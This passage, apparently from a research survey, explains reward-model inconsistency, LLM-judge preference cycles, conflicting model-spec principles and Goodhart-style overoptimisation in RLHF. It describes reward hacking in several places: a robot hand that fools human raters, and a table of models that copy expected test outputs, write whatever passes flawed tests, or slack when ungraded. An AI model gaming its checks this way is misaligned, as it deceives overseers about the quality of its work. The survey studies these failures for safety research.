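A reward model can also miss a change in meaning. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Given one of the prompts, reward models built on a small Llama model scored the right answer above the partner prompt's answer only 53.6% of the time. The researchers chose correctly 82.8% of the time on a sample. On ordinary test comparisons, the same kind of reward model was correct about 76% of the time. The gap probably arises because both responses in an ordinary comparison address the prompt, so a reward model can learn to judge them without checking that the answer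 fits the question.

Shen and colleagues also held the answer fixed and varied the prompt. The reward models scored an answer higher with its own prompt than with the lookalike prompt 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. Bradley–Terry training gives little reason to expect more, because it constrains only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts therefore need not share a zero point. Different zero points don't change the ideal RLHF policy, but they could mislead a developer who filters a dataset by keeping every response above a fixed score.

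To test whether these failures affect the trained policy, the researchers trained two policies on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. One used an ordinary reward model, and the other used a reward model fine-tuned on lookalike prompts. Human raters judged the answers to 500 questions. The average usefulness rating was 50.9% with the ordinary reward model and 57.8% with the fine-tuned one, while relevance and factual accuracy barely changed. But the fine-tuning also made reward models slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons, so greater consistency may not explain the whole gain.

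### Judges that compare answers directly

Developers can instead show a language model two responses and ask which is better. They use these judges to rank models and to supply preference labels for training. Because the judge compares pairs without scoring each response, its verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The order of presentation alone can produce a cycle of preferences. A judge that always picks the first response will choose A when shown A then B, B when shown B then C, and C when shown C then A. Some small models come close to this. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between hotel rooms and excluded several small models that consistently picked the first room whatever its features.

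In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) reduced the effect of answer order by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023, to judge responses from AlpacaEval, which ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. In sets of three answers, GPT-4-Turbo formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) on 4% of instructions when the answering models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21–23% of instructions regardless of the gap in ability, hardly better than the 25% expected from a judge that flips a coin for each pair.

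The order of the responses affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. But order cannot be the only cause of cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because some of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles even when all three stayed the same after the responses were swapped. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, just as a person might notice friendliness in one comparison and accuracy in the next.

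Cycles on single instructions largely cancelled out when the researchers averaged over the whole benchmark, and the overall win rates contained no cycles. The rankings still depended on the choice of baseline. When the researchers used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only a fifth of the models kept the same rank throughout.

Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.81 to 0.85. Keeping a single baseline but correcting for the judge's bias towards long answers raised it to 0.95. The Chatbot Arena ranking had itself been adjusted for style, which favours the length correction, but the results still suggest that the length bias distorted the ranking more than the cycles in the judge's preferences did.

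### Order, cycles and negation

Passing one test of consistency says little about the others. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, gave ten language models three tests:

- Transitivity: the share of five-item sets in which the model's choices contain no cycle.
- Commutativity: the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two items swap places.
- Negation invariance: the share of pairs on which the model reverses its answer when the question asks for the opposite relation, such as which item is worse instead of better.

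When the models judged the coherence of summaries, they scored 83–96% on transitivity, 53–78% on commutativity and 49–85% on negation invariance. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 95% on transitivity but only 60% on commutativity and 51% on negation invariance.

Order bias can produce a high transitivity score. If researchers ask about each pair once and always show the item higher on a list first, a judge that always picks the first item will reproduce the list's order and never form a cycle. This complicates the results of *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024), which calculated transitivity separately for each order of presentation. The five models it tested scored 89–97% on transitivity but changed their verdicts on 17–33% of pairs when the order changed. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers to the underlying questions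 but was the least consistent on both measures.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the models to rank four options from best to worst, and then from worst to best. The second ranking was the exact reverse of the first only 28–45% of the time. However, the options came from multiple-choice exam questions, where the order of the three wrong answers may not mean much.

Longer menus reveal more inconsistency than pairs do. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models on film recommendations. The models violated transitivity 5–13% of the time and independence of irrelevant alternatives 30–59% of the time.

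Asking a judge to reason before it answers doesn't reliably make it more consistent. In Liu and colleagues' summary task, reasoning first cut the transitivity of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B from 95% to 74%. They suspect that each chain of reasoning brings in a slightly different standard. Xu and colleagues also found that reasoning made cycles more common, although it reduced order bias.

### Repairing the training comparisons

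Liu and colleagues propose REPAIR, a method that removes contradictions from the comparisons before a judge learns from them. It ranks the items by each item's wins minus losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and then replaces the original comparisons with those that the ranking implies. Another version also adds the same comparisons with the question negated.

The researchers tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries after reversing 10% of the labels. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the noisy data and on the repaired data. Fine-tuning on the noisy data raised transitivity from 81% to 92% and commutativity from 70% to 88%, while the repaired data brought them to 95% and 91%. Negation invariance stayed near 61% until training included negated questions, when it rose to 88%. The repair made the judge more consistent but did not improve its agreement with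 human judgements, which was about 70% in all three cases.

REPAIR also involves a choice about how to combine votes. It ranks by wins minus losses, which is the same as ranking by Borda count when every pair appears equally often. With the five raters from the previous section, it would put B first and then train the judge to prefer B to A, although three of the five raters prefer A. The repaired data are free of contradictions partly because the method overrides some raters' preferences.

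The researchers also argue that transitivity makes a judge more useful for sorting long lists, because sorting algorithms infer many comparisons instead of asking the judge to make them. Their results only weakly support this. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was more transitive than GPT-3.5-Turbo (93% against 83%), but its rankings correlated with human rankings almost equally well (0.34 in both cases). Mistral-7B was the second most transitive of the five models, but it produced the worst rankings and agreed least often with people on individual pairs.

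### Prices that do not match comparisons

These tests all concern the order in which options are ranked, but a system that acts on numerical judgements also needs the sizes of the gaps between options to agree. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and asked for dollar values in two ways. They asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. They also presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

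Suppose a model estimates that flight X is worth $400 to a customer and flight Y is worth $450. If X costs $300 and Y costs $380, X leaves the customer $100 better off and Y leaves them $70 better off, so Y's price would have to fall by $30 to make the two equal. If the model's direct estimate of that price change is a $10 cut, it conflicts with the valuations, although both still favour X. If the direct estimate is a $10 increase, it favours Y while the valuations favour X.

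The comparisons must also agree with one another. If offer B is worth $20 more than A, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C must be worth $50 more than A. An answer of $5 would preserve the order, but no set of dollar values could produce all three differences. One utility function fits all the comparisons only if the differences around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero.

Ford and colleagues asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three customer descriptions for each, making nine cases. They put each question to each model 15 times and averaged the answers, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They then found the set of item values that best fit all the averages and tested whether the remaining error was larger than chance would produce. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, they rejected the hypothesis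 that the answers fit a single utility function in all nine cases. For Qwen 3.6 27B they rejected it in four. Qwen also had the largest errors on hotels, so noisier answers may explain why it had fewer rejections.

The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the item valuations and the direct comparison differed detectably in 42–88% of cases but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2–13%. Most of the contradictions would therefore have changed an estimated value without changing the choice between two offers.

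Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar conflicts between people's prices and choices in 1971. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results do not show whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for. Their test also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which would be false for someone on a tight budget. They did not study AI judges that grade responses, but their result gives developers a reason to check whether a judge's numerical scores and pairwise verdicts use the same scale before combining them.

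### When written principles conflict

Some developers write down how a model should behave in a model specification, sometimes called a constitution. In training, a language model can grade responses against this document, and the grades serve as the reward.

Principles that are sensible on their own can favour different responses to the same request. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who will address a company's board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. A principle of carrying out the task as requested favours writing the paragraph, while a principle of serving the business favours warning the user that the saving is uncertain.

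If two principles conflict and the specification doesn't rank them, its preferences are incomplete, but the grader still has to choose. It may follow one principle on one request and the other on a similar request, in which case the rewards don't fit a single ranking. Counting how many principles favour each response doesn't fix this, because three principles can form a Condorcet cycle, just as three groups of raters can.

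Zhang and colleagues searched for such conflicts by drawing random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, and also produced versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one side. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and a language model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The models' answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests.

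Models from different companies may diverge because their developers want different things. The researchers therefore separately checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
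|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. Zhang and colleagues read examples of these failures and found both contradictions between principles and ambiguous wording. However, the five models come from one company and may share a fault, so a failure by all five does not prove that the rules contradict each other. The researchers also wrote the requests to provoke conflict, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday use.

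The last row shows a different gap in the specification, which permitted very different answers without ranking them. On these 17.9% of requests, at least two of the five answers were three or more points apart on the seven-point scale, yet all five passed. A policy rewarded only for compliance would receive the same reward for each, so which one it gave would depend on its earlier training.

The judges often disagreed too, even though each had the full specification. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The failure rate therefore depended heavily on how their verdicts were combined. On the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough.

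### What rubrics and clearer rules can settle

A rubric divides a standard into criteria, such as accuracy and tone, that a grader checks separately. If the grader gives each response a single fixed total, rankings based on those totals cannot form a cycle within a prompt, for the same reason that rankings based on a reward model's scores cannot. Cycles can occur if the grader rescores a response in each comparison, because the response's total may change.

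There is modest evidence so far that a checklist makes AI judges more consistent when they compare pairs. When Xu and colleagues gave their judges a checklist, cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) became only marginally less common. Letting the judges declare ties made cycles more common.

Clearer wording can help when graders interpret the same rule differently. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement among their judges to differing interpretations, and suggest using these cases to find where a specification needs better definitions, more examples or explicit treatment of edge cases.

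When two clear principles conflict, graders have to decide how much each one matters. Suppose a rubric scores accuracy and friendliness out of 10. Response A gets 9 and 5, and response B gets 7 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 15 to 14. If accuracy counts double, A wins by 23 to 22. If the rubric left out the weights, graders could agree on every score and still rank the responses differently.

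Developers can rank the principles instead of weighting them, so that friendliness matters only when two responses are equally accurate. This rule orders every pair, but it lets the smallest gain in accuracy outweigh any loss of friendliness. If the grader applies it to average scores, the rule also violates continuity, which requires that when A ranks above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A scores 8 for accuracy and 9 for friendliness, B scores 8 and 5, and C scores 7 and 9. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, but any gamble between A and C, even one with a 99.9% chance of A, has an average accuracy below 8 and so ranks below B. Therefore, no single numerical reward, averaged over outcomes, can reproduce the rule.

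A clear and complete rubric can also reward the wrong thing. If a rubric gave marks for putting the final answer in a box, graders would rarely disagree, but they would be rewarding the same formatting that led reward models to make errors on RewardBench's maths items.

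## What happens when a model is optimised against a flawed reward?

A grader that overrates long answers does little harm while it only marks existing responses. Once its scores become the reward, the policy learns to produce whatever scores well. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it makes overrated responses more likely as well as good ones. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

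### An example with three responses

Gans (2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. A starting policy gives one of three responses to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
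| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward would pass most ordinary tests. Its correlation with quality is 0.88 across the starting policy's responses. In pairs of different responses sampled from that policy, it would score the better response higher 92% of the time. Its errors all involve C, which the starting policy seldom produces.

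RLHF with a KL penalty weights each starting probability by e^(reward/β) (see the first section), so a smaller β means harder optimisation. In the table below, the first and last values of average quality come from Gans, and the rows between follow from the same formula.

| β | KL divergence | Probability of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
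| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training helps because it moves probability from B to A. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way left to raise the reward is to replace A with C, which gains 0.02 points of reward and loses 0.5 points of quality. The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who tracked only the reward would see steady improvement.

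The reward ranks the three responses in the same order throughout, and the fully optimised policy always gives C. Harder optimisation has made the policy's choices more consistent but further from what anybody wanted.

### Noise that wastes effort

Not every error in a reward causes a reversal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. A response's expected quality then rises with its proxy score, but only by the fraction

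variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise in the proxy reward varies as much as quality does, a response that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better, and the other 2 points come from noise. More optimisation always improves quality on average, but by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes responses outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires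 a policy that manipulates the proxy, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

They attribute the fall in true quality under heavy optimisation mainly to extremal Goodhart. Response C is an example, because it hardly ever appears before training and is the response the reward is most wrong about.

### The overoptimisation curves

Finding the turning point with human raters would take a very large number of ratings. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

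They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

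Best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gains, and b sets how quickly they shrink. Both depend on the method and the proxy, and b was smaller for larger reward models. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the curve peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which means picking the best of about 150 responses. It returns to zero at d = 4, where picking the best of about 24 million responses is no better than taking the first.

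The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

More labels helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training a proxy on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but showing it the same comparisons four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This is some evidence that larger models do not exploit a flawed reward sooner, though it comes from two sizes of an old model family.

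The experiments also tested a KL penalty, the usual remedy. It made the gold score level off earlier in training but did not change the gold score a policy reached at any given KL divergence. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping training early, limiting how far the policy could go wrong without directing it towards better responses. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

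Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on them. If a and b stay the same across rounds and the distances d add up, splitting one long run into k rounds raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. The new comparisons would counteract the decline that b describes but not the ordinary noise that lowers a. The researchers derived these predictions from their curves and did not test them.

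Their set-up leaves out errors in human ratings, because it defines the gold model's scores as the truth. In practice, a human rating is itself a proxy for what the person wants. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to make human raters think it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

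### What later work added

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and plotted the trained policies' win rates against d. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

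Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that M comparisons are available, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy within a KL divergence of K can then improve average quality by more than

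σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, and the researchers construct cases that come within a constant factor of it. It implies that extra optimisation stops helping once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. It also implies that more data brings sharply diminishing returns. If every response were relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

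To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each proxy reached at any level of optimisation. Without label noise, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with less than 60% for a straight line in M. But with the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, and they used no human labels.

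### Can a proxy be safe at any level of optimisation?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. This is a strict standard of safety because it covers every pair of policies, including pairs that training would never move between.

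Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can fail this test. Suppose A, B and C have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, as before, and a new proxy scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has an average quality of 0.65 and an average proxy score of 0.65. Switching to always giving B raises the score to 0.8 but lowers the quality to 0.6. This happens because the proxy exaggerates B's advantage over C, and averages depend on the gaps between responses as well as their order.

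When the policy can give any mixture of responses, almost no proxy meets the condition. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, rewards that are unhackable in a nontrivial way must rank all policies in the same order. In the example, the proxy would have to match true quality up to a choice of zero point and unit, which is the same freedom that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows. The requirement is weaker if the policy must always give the same response. The new proxy is then unhackable, because it ranks the responses correctly.

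A learned reward will not meet the full condition, so unhackability is of little use as a test before training. But a reward that fails the test does not necessarily lead to damage. Fully optimising the new proxy, for example, would settle on A, the best response. How much harm training does depends on where the reward's errors lie and how far the policy moves.

### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the reward model's error exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Quality exceeds 10 in about one in 10²³ responses, whereas the error exceeds 10 in one in a thousand. Almost every response that scores above 10 therefore does so because of the error. Statisticians call an error like this one, whose extreme values remain fairly common, heavy-tailed.

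*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and two co-authors on how the effect of optimisation depends on the tails of the distributions of quality and the proxy's error. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation keeps improving quality. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of quality, the correlation between proxy and quality among the top-scoring responses falls to zero, and further optimisation no longer improves quality. If the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation reduces quality, in some cases without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.

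For quality to fall below its starting level, large errors must also tend to accompany poor quality, as they do in response C. If errors are independent of quality, selecting high-scoring responses can erase all the earlier gains, but it cannot make the average response worse than it was before optimisation.

A KL penalty limits this damage less than one might expect. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when the error has a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. In the error distribution above, for example, the average error is 1.5, and an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion responses. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average error to about 150 at a KL divergence of 0.22. If the policy instead produces errors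 above 100 million 0.01% of the time, the average error rises to about 15,000 while the KL divergence falls to 0.0045.

The trick works because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes, while the error can grow much faster. It fails when errors are normally distributed. A policy at a KL divergence of 0.0045 can raise the average of a normally distributed error by less than 0.1 standard deviations, by the same argument that Aouad and colleagues use for quality.

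Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Their theorem is therefore more relevant to rewards that developers might use in future, such as profits or page views, than to current reward models. Capping the reward would also prevent the exploit, but every response above the cap would then get the same reward.

### A penalty for rare responses

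*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, defines reward hacking for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. By this definition, the three-response policy is reward hacking at β = 0.005 but not at β = 0.01.

Their remedy replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which averages the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one over the trained policy's responses, then subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If training raises a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, the ratio is 10 billion but its logarithm is only 23, so χ² penalises the change far more heavily.

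The penalty comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ

The second term in the brackets is the most that the proxy's error could have contributed. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, χ² is 0.36 and the formula guarantees that average quality rises by at least 0.056, while the actual rise is 0.081. At β = 0.005, χ² is 23 and the formula guarantees only that average quality falls by no more than 0.20, and it falls by 0.19.

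A developer can estimate ρ by having people carefully rate a sample of the starting policy's responses, with no knowledge of responses that have not yet appeared. If those ratings are inaccurate, the guarantee may not hold. For an agent that acts over many steps, the penalty compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues report that χ² penalties prevented reward hacking better than KL penalties in four settings, including RLHF.

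The χ² penalty also discourages excellent responses if the starting policy rarely produces them. It would have penalised C just as strongly if C had been an excellent but rare answer.

### Asking several reward models

Some of a reward model's errors come from accidents of its training, such as its random initial weights. Developers can train several reward models and optimise a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest score any of them gives. Suppose a second reward model scores A, B and C at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35. The lowest scores are then 0.60, 0.48 and 0.35, and full optimisation leads to A.

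This works only if the models make different mistakes. If the second model also gave C 0.64, taking the lowest score would still favour C. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles greatly reduced overoptimisation in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. But *Helping or Herding?* (Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because some errors appeared in every member. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

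Pretraining reward models separately cannot remove a bias that comes from the raters. If the raters' comparisons favour long answers, every reward model trained on them tends to favour long answers too. Agreement between the models then shows that they learned the same preference from the data, but that preference may be wrong.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Some failures occur because the designer never considered a situation at all. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent does not take the stated reward as the goal. It treats the reward as evidence about the goal, on the assumption that the designer chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

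P(true reward, given stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward, given true reward) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is high if following the stated reward in the designer's environment would have served that true reward well.

Their main example is a robot that crosses terrain. Its designer wrote a reward with grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot then encounters lava. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or would destroy the robot, because the environment they imagined had no lava. The stated reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before. If there is a 10% chance that crossing lava loses 100 points, and crossing saves 2 points of travel, the expected result is a loss of 8 points, so the robot should go around. An agent that took the stated reward literally might give lava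 a penalty of zero and walk into it.

The same reasoning applies to response C. Raters rarely saw it when comparing responses from the starting policy, so the reward model's high score for it is weak evidence that they would like it. But the method needs a list of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and a realistic account of how designers choose rewards. Researchers can supply both for a robot on a grid, but nobody has a comparable list for everything people want from a language model. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar would also refuse much useful work.

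Uncertainty about the goal is also a reason to optimise less. Gans considers a policy trained on one weighting of several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when users may later want a different weighting. If the two weightings have different best responses, enough optimisation for the first makes the policy perform worse under the second than a system that keeps a range of responses and selects among them later. Gans therefore recommends selecting responses at the point of use, or using a stronger KL penalty if the computing for this is too expensive. However, best-of-n sampling also selects at the point of use, and Gao and colleagues' curves show that it too overoptimises a flawed proxy.

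### How much a safe reward would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and fully maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. They call the result catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold, which they set no higher than the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the goal. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

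The paper asks how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In the paper's simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can reach only some of them. The proxy must contain at least

(1 / chance that a given outcome is reachable) × D

bits, where D is the KL divergence between two coins. One lands heads as often as the designer requires a safe outcome, and the other lands heads as often as a random outcome is safe. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer requires safety at least half the time, and one outcome in a million is reachable. D is then 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The number is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable, so the proxy has to identify safe ones across the whole range.

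That is under 300 kilobytes. Any reward model is larger than that, but its size doesn't measure how much information it contains about what people want. For an agent that maintains a company's software, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the theorem is alarming therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard it is to predict which ones an agent can reach, and nobody has measured either.

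It also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other. Learning that one blackout is bad would then reveal nothing about a second blackout an hour later. Reward models are useful because such lessons do carry over. The paper extends the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same value and the groups are unconnected. The researchers argue that the requirement stays very large even then, but they assume that similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. They leave richer forms of generalisation to future work, and a critic would object most strongly to this omission.

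A companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value, then however little information the designer can supply, some proxy optimised to a limited degree does better than the uninformed policy. The three-response table follows the same pattern, with moderate optimisation raising quality to 0.86 and full optimisation cutting it to 0.4. The theorem proves that a suitable level of optimisation exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

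Maier and colleagues argue that no one can predict when further optimisation will become harmful, because that would require knowing the tail of the reward error's distribution, and nobody can specify that error. They conclude that developers of general-purpose systems need a principled limit on optimisation, and they regard harmful overoptimisation as the plausible default. Their view of the default is a judgement that does not follow from the theorems about tails, which cover only particular distributions. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak in quality for a new reward model from its size, but they had a gold model to measure quality against.

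Developers without a gold model can keep collecting human ratings during training and stop when quality begins to fall, but they find the peak only after the policy has passed it. They can return to an earlier version of a chatbot that has started to pad its answers, but doing so with an agent would not undo a blackout it had caused. For agents that could cause such harm, Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as people observe what the agent does, though their theorem about fixed rewards does not cover this approach.

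## What does training on a proxy do to a model's values?

A trained model eventually encounters situations where no grader scores it. Its behavior there depends on what it learned from the reward, and it could have learned any of several things and still scored high in training.

A model rewarded when the programs it writes pass a set of tests might have learned to write programs that work, as the developers intended. It might have made the proxy its goal and learned to get past whatever check will grade it. Or it might have picked up habits with no goal behind them, such as copying the expected outputs into the program whenever it can see the tests. A developer can't tell these apart from the pass rate alone, but they lead to different behaviour in other situations.

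| Situation | Model that wants working programs | Model that wants to pass the check | Model with habits from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests contain a mistake | Writes a correct program and fails | Writes whatever passes | Copies the expected outputs |
| The tests are hidden | Writes a correct program | Guesses what the tests cover | Writes an ordinary program |
| Nobody will grade the work | Writes a correct program | Makes little effort | Copies the expected outputs if it sees any |

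A model that pursued the check everywhere would be consistent but low in fidelity, like the word-counting grader. Habits tied to particular contexts could also make a model less consistent, because it may favour honest work in one setting and cheating in another.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming what the model wants. The mechanics of training show why. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

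advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

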